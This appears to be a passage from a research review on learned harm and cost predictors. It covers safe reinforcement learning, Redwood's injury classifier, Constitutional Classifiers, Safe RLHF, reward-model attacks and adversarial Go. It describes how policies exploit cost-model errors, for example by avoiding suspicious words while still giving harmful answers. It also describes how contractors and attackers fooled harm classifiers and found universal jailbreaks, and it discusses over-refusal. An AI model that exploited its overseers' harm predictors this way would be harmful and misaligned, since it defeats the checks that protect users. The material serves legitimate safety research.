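| Robot | Imitation of the data | BCQ-Lag (Lagrange multiplier) | CPQ (pessimistic cost critic) | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 / 4.36 | 0.99 / 8.40 | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98 / 19.04 | 1.06 / 63.94 | 0.71 / 14.70 | 0.86 / 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.76 / 12.14 | 0.81 / 14.92 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.79 |
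| Walker2D | 0.78 / 5.38 | 0.80 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.30 |

BCQ-Lag exceeded the cost limit on three robots, by factors of 8 to 64. An underestimated cost does not explain all of this, because plain imitation has no cost critic and still exceeded the limit by factors of 4 to 19. Much of the recorded behaviour was unsafe. But BCQ-Lag incurred more cost than imitation on those three robots, even though its multiplier should have reduced the cost, as we would expect if its critic underestimated cost.

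Pessimism alone was not reliable either. CPQ kept three robots within the limit but exceeded it almost fifteenfold on HalfCheetah. DRCORL met the limit on all four robots, but it differs from CPQ in several ways, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the critics and how much from staying close to the data.

### Other causes of violations

Safe reinforcement learning agents also break limits even when the critic is accurate. One reason is that λ reacts late. Step 4 adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. λ grows as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The heavy penalty then drives the cost well below the limit, and λ begins to shrink. *SGPC* (2026) explains that reward can then dominate again and carry the policy back out of the safe region.

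Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings by adding two terms to the update, one that responds to the size of the current violation and one that responds to how fast the cost is rising. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, used a controller designed to cancel disturbances, which reduced the number of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%. These best-case reductions came from a better rule for λ, without correcting the critic's bias.

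The share of a violation that comes from the critic can be separated from the rest with a simple identity:

Q_c − d = (Q_c − Q̂_c) + (Q̂_c − d).

The first term on the right is the gap, and the second is the excess in the critic's estimate that λ has not removed. If the true cost is 12, the estimate 11 and the limit 10, each accounts for half of the violation. If the estimate is 9, the gap of 3 accounts for all of it, and the policy would be under the limit if the critic were right. Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues plot the bias and the cost during training. Their plots show that the two problems occur together, but not how much each contributes to the violation.

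Experiments that remove one repair at a time are more informative. When Wu and colleagues set k to zero and kept the augmented Lagrangian, violations rose significantly, and on two navigation tasks the policy never settled within the limit. When they kept the raised estimate and removed the augmented Lagrangian, the policy oscillated severely, which hurt both reward and compliance. So neither the bias nor the instability explains all the violations. Gao and colleagues likewise reduced violations by adding their memory to PID Lagrangian, which already had the improved rule for λ.

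A raised estimate could reduce violations even when the critic is unbiased, by acting like a stricter limit. Gao and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the memory-based cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Rewards fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. A larger margin therefore doesn't reliably make the agent safer, and it seems to matter that the extra cost falls on the dangerous states.

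Together, the results indicate that underestimation is a substantial cause of violations, particularly for off-policy methods, where it also misdirects λ. They are weaker evidence of how much of the underestimation comes from selection. In tasks with sparse costs, a shortage of examples may cause more of it than selection does.

The costs that designers choose can also lead to unsafe behaviour, even if the critic predicts those costs perfectly. Li and colleagues gave a simulated car a higher cost for collisions than for lesser violations. The car learned to drive off the road, which had a lower cost, rather than to avoid other vehicles.

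### What pessimism costs in reward

Raising the estimate rules out some safe policies. If the limit is 10 and the margin is 1, the agent has to reject a policy with a true cost of 9.5, even if it earns far more reward than the next best one. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a larger k generally lowered the cost but could also limit the reward. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that stricter safety thresholds slowed learning of the task.

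Staying safe can greatly reduce an agent's reward when it can't gather new data. CPQ had a perfect safety record on Ant, but its reward was −1.01, worse than the worst episode in the dataset. On Walker2D it earned 0.08, while imitation earned 0.78. DRCORL lost much less reward, earning between 0.68 and 0.88. BCQ-Lag earned the most on HalfCheetah, but at 64 times the cost limit, so its higher reward doesn't show that its policy was better.

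Safety figures alone can also hide excessive caution. Li and colleagues tested driving policies in 2,000 simulated episodes per scenario. When overtaking on a highway with their own method, the car collided 99 times and never exceeded the one-minute limit for reaching its destination. With a method that used the same type of critic but explored differently, the car collided 97 times and ran out of time in another 887 episodes. The researchers trained each method only once on these scenarios, so small differences may be due to chance.

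Pessimism doesn't always reduce reward. Wu and colleagues tested their method on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the limit concerned the advertisers' return on investment and the policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, the method brought in more than twice as much as the best of four other methods, and it violated the limit 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the others. A 17% violation rate would be unacceptable if the violations were injuries, but the result shows that judging the limit more accurately can both increase reward and reduce violations.

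The number of updates also affects the trade-off. Wu and colleagues ran the competing methods on two tasks with 1, 10 and 20 updates per step of experience. The extra updates raised the reward but did not improve compliance with the limit. Their own method used 20 updates in most tasks and complied well. However, when Li and colleagues applied it to tasks with sparse costs of 0 or 1, a high number of updates quickly made the policy overcautious, so they used only one. A likely reason is that with frequent updates the policy exploits the critic's errors more fully, so it takes too many risks if the critic underestimates costs and becomes overcautious if the critic deliberately overestimates them.

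## Harm classifiers for text and the injury classifier experiment

A simulator can measure the true harm of a robot's action, but only for accidents that someone has programmed it to detect. People can judge the harm in a text by reading it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this to find out how reliable a harm predictor could become. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses a deliberately simple task in which a language model adds a sentence to a story and a classifier blocks the sentence if a character is injured in it. The task stands in for settings where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

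### The filter

The prompt is three sentences of fan fiction. A generator, which is a language model trained on such stories, proposes the next sentence. The classifier takes the prompt and the proposed sentence and returns a probability of injury. If the probability is above a threshold, the generator proposes a different sentence. Here the plan is the proposed sentence, ĉ is the classifier's score, and c is the verdict of human readers.

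The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled texts, about 10% of them injurious. Injuries are rare in ordinary stories, so they picked passages likely to contain one. They also counted every text that labellers marked "Unsure" as injurious, to make the classifier cautious.

To set the threshold, the researchers asked readers to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences. They lowered it as far as they could while remaining confident that readers would prefer the filtered sentence at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no loss of quality. The resulting threshold was about 0.2%, so the system discarded a sentence if the classifier gave it a 1-in-500 chance or more of containing an injury. The system rejected about a quarter of harmless texts, but readers hardly noticed because the generator could try again.

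### Three rounds of attack

Ziegler and colleagues then looked for injurious texts that the classifier accepted, and trained on them. They did this in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote prompts and continuations on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a text if they thought it injurious and the score was below 5%. This gave 1,492 texts for training.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful texts. The researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, which added 12,514.
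3. Contractors revised texts with a search tool. It highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements, sorted by how far each would lower it. This added 4,904.

Human labellers checked the new texts, since some turned out to be harmless. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one ordinary text for every adversarial one they added, so that all four versions learned from the same number of examples.

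The tool in the third round is much like a planner, since it uses the predictor's gradients and scores to find changes that lower predicted harm. But the contractor is deliberately attacking the predictor, and has to lower ĉ while keeping the injury in the text so that c stays high.

### Random tests and searches

For the final test, the researchers collected 100,033 new texts without selecting for injuries. Labellers found 2,447 injurious ones.

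| Classifier | Threshold | Injurious texts missed | Harmless texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| After round 1 | 0.208% | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| After round 2 | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| After round 3 | 0.18% | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

The false negative rate is about 0.1% for every version, so adversarial training made no visible difference, but the test couldn't have shown a modest one. Halving the rate would have cut the expected number of misses from two to one, a drop that could easily happen by chance. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%.

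Contractors who searched for failures found them much faster than random sampling would have. These are the average times they needed to find one text that fooled the classifier:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After round 3 | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

In the random test set, the original classifier missed an injury about once in 50,000 texts. Someone reading a random text every ten seconds would need around 140 hours to find one of these misses, while a contractor using the tool needed 13 minutes.

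The two results are compatible because they concern different distributions of text. The random test estimates how often the classifier misses an injury in sentences like the generator's. The search times measure how long it takes to find a missed injury when a person can write any text, including text the generator would almost never produce. A predictor can therefore have a very low false negative rate and still have errors that a short search can find.

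The relevant figure depends on how the system produces its candidates. Redwood's generator wrote sentences without regard to the classifier's score and usually needed only a few attempts, so the random test is the better guide to its failures. An agent that kept revising a sentence until the score was low would be more like the contractors, except that it could also lower the score by removing the injury. The 13-minute figure therefore shows that a modest search can find the classifier's errors, but not how often a planner would end up with one.

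Adversarial training roughly doubled the search times. Later versions also missed fewer of the texts that had fooled earlier ones. Texts that fooled the final version worked nearly as well against its predecessors, so most of its remaining weaknesses were also present in earlier versions. The injuries that the classifier missed also seemed to become less flagrant. The worst text sampled from the original classifier's misses concerned a character who had lost a hand, while the worst from the final version's only implied that someone's father had died. This is weak evidence, since a single researcher rated ten texts per version.

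### Redwood's revision

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* gives a much less favourable account. The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they "fell well short of that target". They still saw failures in random samples, and adversarial training had not made these rarer. They also regretted the positive tone of their first announcement and added a note to it.

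The classifier also still made flagrant errors. A researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a text in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, below the threshold of every version.

The classifier had barely learned from the adversarial texts. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it rated as harmless more than 99% of the third-round texts that had been kept out of training, although most were injurious. According to Redwood, the model was too small to learn much from around 6,000 such examples.

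It is then unclear why the contractors' task became harder. Redwood suspects that the classifier had learned to give higher scores to texts with telltale signs of these methods, without getting better at recognising injuries. With a threshold as low as 0.2%, a slightly higher score for anything in that style could be enough to block it. If this is right, we can infer little from the longer search times about an agent that searches differently, because its harmful outputs needn't share the contractors' style.

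Redwood thinks mistakes in the training process could explain the outcome, so it doesn't regard the project as a clean negative result. The instructions rewarded contractors for low scores, so they wrote borderline cases, and few flagrant injuries entered the training data. The team also updated the classifier only once during the third round, which let contractors reuse the same simple tactics. Redwood thinks the project shows that a team that makes many mistakes won't easily get a robust classifier, but gives little evidence about what better execution could achieve.

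The classifier had only 304 million parameters, so its failures may not tell us much about larger models. Ziegler and colleagues agreed that many failures came from its limited abilities and that a larger model would do substantially better. They still expected the situation to be qualitatively the same, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people do. Language models have become much better since then, which strengthens the objection. A reader of Redwood's revision had already found that GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes when asked to go through the text step by step, but the researcher had written that text to fool a different classifier. A fair test would run the same search against the larger model and record how long it took.

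Redwood also concluded that it had studied the wrong kind of failure. Its classifier could fail by accident, when it didn't recognize that a scene involved an injury. The team was more worried about catastrophes that an AI system can cause only because it is skilled, and proposed to study those instead. For an agent that relies on a learned harm predictor, though, accidental failures are the relevant kind, because the predictor doesn't have to be skilled to rate a harmful plan as safe.

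### Harm classifiers since 2025

Developers now train much larger harm classifiers and use them in commercial products. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models generated the training texts from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. They also generated attacks for the classifiers to learn from, so this too is a form of adversarial training.

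The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested only the prototype. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one participant in a public challenge found a universal jailbreak.

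In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured robustness by how much searching it took to find a failure. They counted a high-risk failure when a single attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
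| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 failures, so a single failure could partly be luck. Specialists outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

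Attackers who found a high-risk failure in the third system had spent 33 hours on average, far longer than Redwood's contractors needed. This shows that well-resourced developers can make the search much slower, though it can still succeed. It doesn't show that the new classifiers are 75 times as robust as Redwood's, because a contractor needed only one misjudged text and these attackers needed a method that worked on several questions.

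The final system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or about one request in 2,000. Redwood could reject a quarter of harmless sentences because its generator wrote replacements. Someone whose harmless chemistry question is refused doesn't get a replacement answer, so a commercial classifier has to refuse a much smaller share of harmless requests.

Anthropic has since had to adjust this balance again. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards were deliberately cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains how the company then rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally reacted to harmful content. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that blocked biology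 requests fell by about 85% as a result. For cybersecurity, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports a reduction of roughly 60% for some users. Both figures describe everyday use, so they don't show whether the classifiers have become easier or harder to fool.

### Training a language model against a cost model

In all these tests, the people searching for errors wanted the classifier to fail. A language model trained to get low harm scores is more like the agents in the previous sections, because it can lower its score either by writing less harmful text or by writing text whose harm the classifier underestimates.

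*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that a second model, trained on human preferences, scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the second model with two: a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model C that scores harm. Training maximises the average reward of the language model, which is the policy, while holding its average cost below a limit. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of the cost, as in the methods for simulated robots.

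To train the cost model, crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe and ranked the responses to the same prompt by harmfulness. For a pair in which response *h* is more harmful than response *s*, the training loss contains the term

−log σ(C(h) − C(s)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a number into a probability. This term teaches the cost model to rank responses. For each of the two responses, the loss also contains −log σ(C) if it is unsafe and −log σ(−C) if it is safe. These label terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. A score of 2 then corresponds to an 88% probability of being unsafe, and a score of −2 to 12%.

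Here too the limit applies to an average, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If nine responses score −1 and one scores 6, the average is −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero. A policy can also offset a harmful response by making harmless ones score even lower, which need not make them any safer.

Dai and colleagues trained the model Alpaca-7B in three rounds. In each round, they collected new responses from the current model, had people label them, and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still led to harmful answers.

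Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to a set of evaluation prompts harmful, and 2.45% after the third round of optimisation. This is good evidence that optimising against a learned harm score can greatly reduce actual harm, at least when people keep correcting the score. But the cost model changed between rounds, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a policy kept training against the same one.

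The cost model's accuracy at classifying responses as safe or unsafe was 95.6% in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The drop may have occurred because the policy had moved toward responses that are hard to judge, but the researchers had also added difficult prompts, which could explain it just as well.

*BeaverTails* (2023) provides weaker evidence for Safe RLHF. It shows that the cost model's scores fell after training, but training lowers those scores whether or not the responses become less harmful.

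### What the cost model gets wrong

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to words instead of meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model gives this harmless answer a harm score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. They warn that a harmful answer without suspicious words can pass as safe for the same reason. A policy trained against such a model could lower its harm score by avoiding suspicious words while still giving harmful answers.

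Pandit and colleagues also object to learning from rankings. Five safe responses to a prompt give ten pairs to compare but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could push the least safe response's score above zero even though it is harmless. However, this depends on how often the loss counts each label. In Dai and colleagues' published loss, every comparison comes with two label terms, so the comparisons don't outnumber the labels.

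As an alternative, Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, and used it to train their own policy. They then had both policies answer 1,000 prompts, scored all the answers with both cost models, and asked human experts to check them.

| Answers from | Cost model | Accepted as safe | Harmful among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
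| Safe RLHF policy | New classifier | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| New policy | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| New policy | New classifier | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The Safe RLHF cost model rejected hundreds of answers that the experts considered safe. It even rejected over 90% of the answers from the policy trained with Safe RLHF, which suggests that the prompts or the cut-off differed from those used in training.

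The new classifier is much less overcautious, but it also misses a larger share of the harmful answers. For the Safe RLHF policy, it accepted 72 harmful answers and rejected 214 answers. Even if all 214 were harmful, its false negative rate would be 72 / 286, or 25%. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted 8 harmful answers out of at least 72, so its rate is at most 11%. If only safety matters, the cost model is the better filter on these answers, despite its worse judgement.

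The table also offers a rough test of whether the policies exploited their cost models. If they had, each cost model should have accepted proportionally more harmful answers from its own policy than from the other one. The Safe RLHF cost model did (8.5% against 5.7%), but those figures rest on 8 and 13 answers. The new classifier did the opposite (6.2% against 9.2%). The comparison is inconclusive because the new policy may write fewer harmful answers, which would lower its share with either cost model.

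### A guarantee about predicted harm

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee to Safe RLHF. During training, they tighten the limit by adding a multiple of the standard deviation of the scores to the average cost. Afterwards, they test the finished policy on prompts they have kept aside. With a limit of zero, the policy passes only if

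average score + t × (standard deviation / √m)

is at most zero, where m is the number of responses and t depends on the desired confidence. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". They prove that it returns an unsafe policy with at most a chosen probability, such as 10%.

In this theorem, a policy is "unsafe" if its average score from the learned cost model is over the limit. The guarantee therefore protects against an unlucky sample of prompts, but not against errors in the cost model. Suppose 400 responses have an average score of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4. For 90% confidence, t is about 1.28 and the upper bound is −0.24, so the policy passes. If the cost model underestimates harm by 1 on average, the policy still passes even though the true average is 0.5. The standard deviation doesn't help, because it measures how much scores vary across responses, not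 the uncertainty in each score.

The limit also has less meaning than in the original method, because Chittepu and colleagues left out the label terms and trained the cost model only on comparisons. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so the data don't determine which score separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

In 30 trials with a small language model, every policy passed the test and stayed within the limit on a larger set of prompts, again according to the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare their policy's responses to 100 new prompts with those of the Safe RLHF policy. GPT-4 judged their policy less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. It had no part in training either policy, so it is less likely to share the cost model's errors. But the less harmful of two responses may still be harmful. The guarantee also assumes that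 prompts in use resemble those in training, and Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase their requests to avoid detection.

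## Whether adversarial training closes the gap

The statistical test that Chittepu and colleagues added to Safe RLHF does not correct the cost model's errors. In adversarial training, researchers try to remove such errors by searching for inputs the model gets wrong, labelling them correctly and training the model on them. Redwood Research had mixed results when it tried this on the injury classifier. Other researchers have tried it on world models, reward models and a Go program.

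### The objective and the loop

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ of a harm predictor ĉ_θ to make its average error small. Adversarial training makes the worst error that a search can find small:

min over θ of E[ max over a in A of (c(a) − ĉ_θ(a)) ],

where A is the set of plans the search may consider and the average runs over situations. The inner maximum is the largest gap in a situation, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights until even that gap is small. Developers have to combine this objective with ordinary training, because a predictor that rated every plan as extremely harmful would satisfy it perfectly.

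Nobody can compute the inner maximum directly, since c(a) is unknown for most plans. In practice, developers approximate it with a loop:

1. Search for plans that the current predictor seems to underestimate.
2. Find out how harmful those plans really are.
3. Retrain the predictor on the old examples and the new ones.
4. Search again, and stop when the search finds nothing.

The gap is *closed* if a new search with the planner's budget finds no plan with a large gap. The search has to be new because a predictor can learn to reject every plan from earlier rounds and still accept other harmful ones.

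The definition allows small errors and limits the budget because a stricter one would be nearly impossible to meet. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. It proves that if policies may change their behaviour over time, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or doesn't distinguish between them at all. However, the theorem sets no minimum size for the difference between the misranked policies, and a planner might never find the pair.

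The argument that the loop will close the gap relies on five premises:

1. The search used in training finds the failures that the planner would find.
2. Developers can label those failures correctly without causing harm.
3. Training on some failures also repairs the others of the same kind.
4. The repair creates no new blind spots.
5. The planner doesn't search harder than the trainer did.

### Does the training search find the planner's failures?

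The most direct approach is to use the planner to search for the model's errors. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with the world model DINO-WM and a planner that uses gradient descent. They took the start and goal of a recorded trajectory, used the planner to generate a plan, ran the plan in a simulator, and trained the model on the resulting trajectory.

They compared this with a method that involves no planner. For each recorded step, it searches for a small change that makes the model's prediction as wrong as possible:

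min over θ of E[ max over small δ_z and δ_a of ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² ].

Here z is the features of the current image, a is a single action, z′ is the features of the next image, and f_θ is the model's prediction of z′. The inner search starts from a small random change, takes one gradient step that increases the error, and cuts the result back to the permitted size. Searches with two or three steps took more compute and weren't consistently better.

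The table gives the success rate over 50 problems per task. For Rope and Granular, in which a robot arm arranges a rope or a pile of particles, it gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the final shape matches the goal.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on the planner's errors | After training on small worst-case changes | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
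| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |
| Rope | 18 | – | 39 | 39 |
| Granular | 74 | – | 79 | 80 |

Training on the planner's own errors made no difference on two of the three tasks where the researchers tried it. Training on small worst-case changes improved the results on all six tasks. The gains on PushT and Wall were eight problems each, so some of that could be luck, but the gains on PointMaze and Reacher were 15 and 17.

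Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the predicted cost. The original model's cost has many small dips as the planned actions vary, and gradient descent can get stuck in them, including some where the plan would fail. A model trained to withstand small changes can't change its prediction so abruptly, so many of the dips disappear. The researchers' plots of the predicted cost on PushT show that it was visibly smoother after this training, while training on the planner's errors had hardly changed it. They conclude that covering more of the situations a planner reaches isn't enough.

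The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the two methods received different amounts of training. Training on the planner's errors used 6,000 trajectories on PushT and 500 on PointMaze, while training on worst-case changes used 20,000 and 2,000. On Wall, both methods used the same trajectories, but training on worst-case changes went through them twice instead of once. More rounds of planning and retraining might have helped.

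Smoothing also can't be expected to remove a wide blind spot. In the example with two variables, u and v, the predictor doesn't use u, so its estimate is perfectly smooth but still wrong. DINO-WM's error about distances on Wall is also wide, since it affects every action. The 96% success rate there doesn't prove that training removed this error, because the agent could replan up to ten times and recover from bad plans.

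CEM may need adversarial training too. Agrawal and colleagues measured almost no gap for CEM on PointMaze, but Tian and colleagues found large losses on Wall. The comparison above tests CEM only with the original model, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training would help where CEM fails.

A third option is to train an attacker. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this for the models that score responses when developers train a language model. These models predict quality instead of harm, so the dangerous error is an overestimate. The attacker is a language model that writes responses, and two reward models score each one. If the targeted model's score R₁ is above average for the prompt, the attacker earns

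R₁ − wR₂,

where R₂ is the other model's score and w is around 10. If R₁ is below average, the attacker earns much less. The scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With w = 10, a response that gets 1.5 from the target and −2 from the other model earns 21.5, while a response that gets 1.5 from both earns −13.5. The attacker therefore learns to write responses on which the two models disagree strongly.

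The method found errors in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. For each model, people judged 50 pairs, each containing one of the attacker's responses and an ordinary response that the model had scored lower. They agreed that the attacker's response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs.

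Bukharin and colleagues also collected responses from a language model trained for too long against each reward model. Only 18% to 24% of these responses were failures by the same test, and many were good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. This is direct evidence that a deliberate attacker finds many more outright failures than a system trained only to score highly, and that the two may find different ones.

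An attacker that looks for disagreement between two reward models can find errors peculiar to one model, but it will miss errors that come from data both models share. If both models overrate a response, R₂ is high, so the attacker avoids that response.

The first premise is therefore doubtful as stated. Training can help without imitating the planner, as training on small worst-case changes did, but none of these searches reliably finds the errors a planner would find. Wide errors and errors common to several models are the most likely to remain after training.

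### Can developers label the failures without causing harm?

In Go, the result of the game labels every failure, and losing does no damage. Labeling a text classifier's failures is nearly as easy, since people can judge a written description of an injury without anyone being hurt. For a robot, finding out whether a plan hurts someone may require carrying it out.

A simulator avoids this where it is accurate enough. Agrawal and colleagues needed a simulator to train on the planner's errors, which they consider a major drawback because most realistic tasks don't have one. If the simulator doesn't model how skin burns, it will label a plan that burns someone as safe, and retraining on that label will reinforce the predictor's mistake.

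Training on small worst-case changes needs no simulator because the formula uses z′, the result of the original action, as the label for the changed action. This is reasonable when a tiny change has a tiny effect. But suppose a robot can hold a glass with a force of 2.0 newtons and drops it at 1.9. If the recorded action used 2.0 and the search changes it to 1.9, the method trains the model to predict that the glass stays in the gripper. Reusing the label fails where safe and harmful plans lie close together, which is where a harm limit requires the most accuracy.

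Bukharin and colleagues also avoid paying for labels, by pairing each successful attack with an ordinary response to the same prompt and assuming the ordinary response is better. To limit labeling errors, they keep only attacks on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly. Judging by the human comparisons, the assumed order is right most of the time but could be wrong or unclear in up to a fifth of cases, depending on the reward model. Some of these mistakes would teach a harm predictor that a harmless plan is dangerous, which reduces usefulness more than safety.

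Poor labels can cancel the benefit of retraining, as the uncorrected position records for Wall did. Tian and colleagues corrected those records without a simulator by reading the agent's position from the camera images already in the data. The planner then solved 85% of the problems and lost only 3% of those it had solved along the way, about as good as with the simulator's positions.

Developers can meet this premise at a reasonable cost for text and for accidents that a simulator can reproduce. They often can't do so for rare physical accidents or for advice whose effects appear only months later, and the failures they can't label are likely to be the ones their predictor handles worst.

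### Does the repair extend to the whole class?

The most thorough test of this premise comes from Go, a board game in which players surround and capture each other's stones. FAR.AI's attacker beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo didn't detect the threat in time. People can learn both to use this attack and to defend against it.

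KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on this attack. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained the attacker further against the retrained KataGo. With 8% of the computation used for the defence, they brought the attacker's win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using only a slight variant of the original attack.

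The researchers then ran the full loop for nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained until its win rate stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the new defender. By the end, the defender lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained on, provided it could search a little before each move.

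New attackers still beat KataGo after adversarial training. The results depend on how much KataGo searches, measured in *visits*, which are roughly the search steps it takes before each move. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

| Attacker | Computation, as share of the defender's | Win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained further from the previous round | 26% | 42% | 65,536 |
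| Trained separately | Under 5% | 81% | 512 |
| The same separately trained attacker | Under 5% | 4% | 4,096 |

The separately trained attacker is the fairer test of a finished defence, because it had no access to the defender's earlier versions. It started from an early, weak version of the original attacker and learned its own method of winning. Like all the attackers from the nine rounds, it captured a ring of stones. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a person who knew how to defend against one could easily defend against the others. The defender had learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

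Replacing KataGo's type of neural network didn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer instead, and an attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played against this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

These failures are significant because Go should favour the defence. The program plays far better than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the developers knew in advance which weakness to repair. Go is also a contest, so learning to resist attacks needn't make a program worse at the game. A household robot's harm predictor has none of these advantages.

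Later work on language models is more encouraging. In *GPT-Red* (2026), attacking and defending models train against each other on a large scale, and the defenders became fairly steadily more resistant to malicious instructions hidden in their input, as measured on tests kept out of training. Training attackers against several defenders at once also made the attacks more varied, and the Go experiments may have lacked that variety.

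In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) had one language model search for flaws in a reward model while a second, the auditor, learned to recognise exploitative responses from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one type of exploit, such as cheating in code, also helped to suppress other types, such as flattery.

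Adversarial training can therefore fix failures beyond those in the training data, and varied attacks probably help. But a better result on held-out attacks doesn't show that the gap is closed. The Go defender also did well against attackers it had already faced, and researchers found its weakness only when they trained new attackers.

### Does the repair create new blind spots?

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests adversarial training on a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. An attacking program learned to fool the network 91.2% of the time. After ten passes of adversarial training, the same program succeeded only 16.2% of the time, and the network's ordinary accuracy fell from about 96% to 94.5%. The researchers then trained a new attacker from scratch. It concentrated on a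 weak point that the first attacker had not exploited, while successful attacks on the old one fell from 36,610 to 1,339.

Similarly, after KataGo's developer trained it on rings of stones, Tseng and colleagues found a completely different weakness. Their attacker could get KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. A rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented KataGo from recapturing, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survived. This attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits, and training it took 6% of the computation used to train KataGo.

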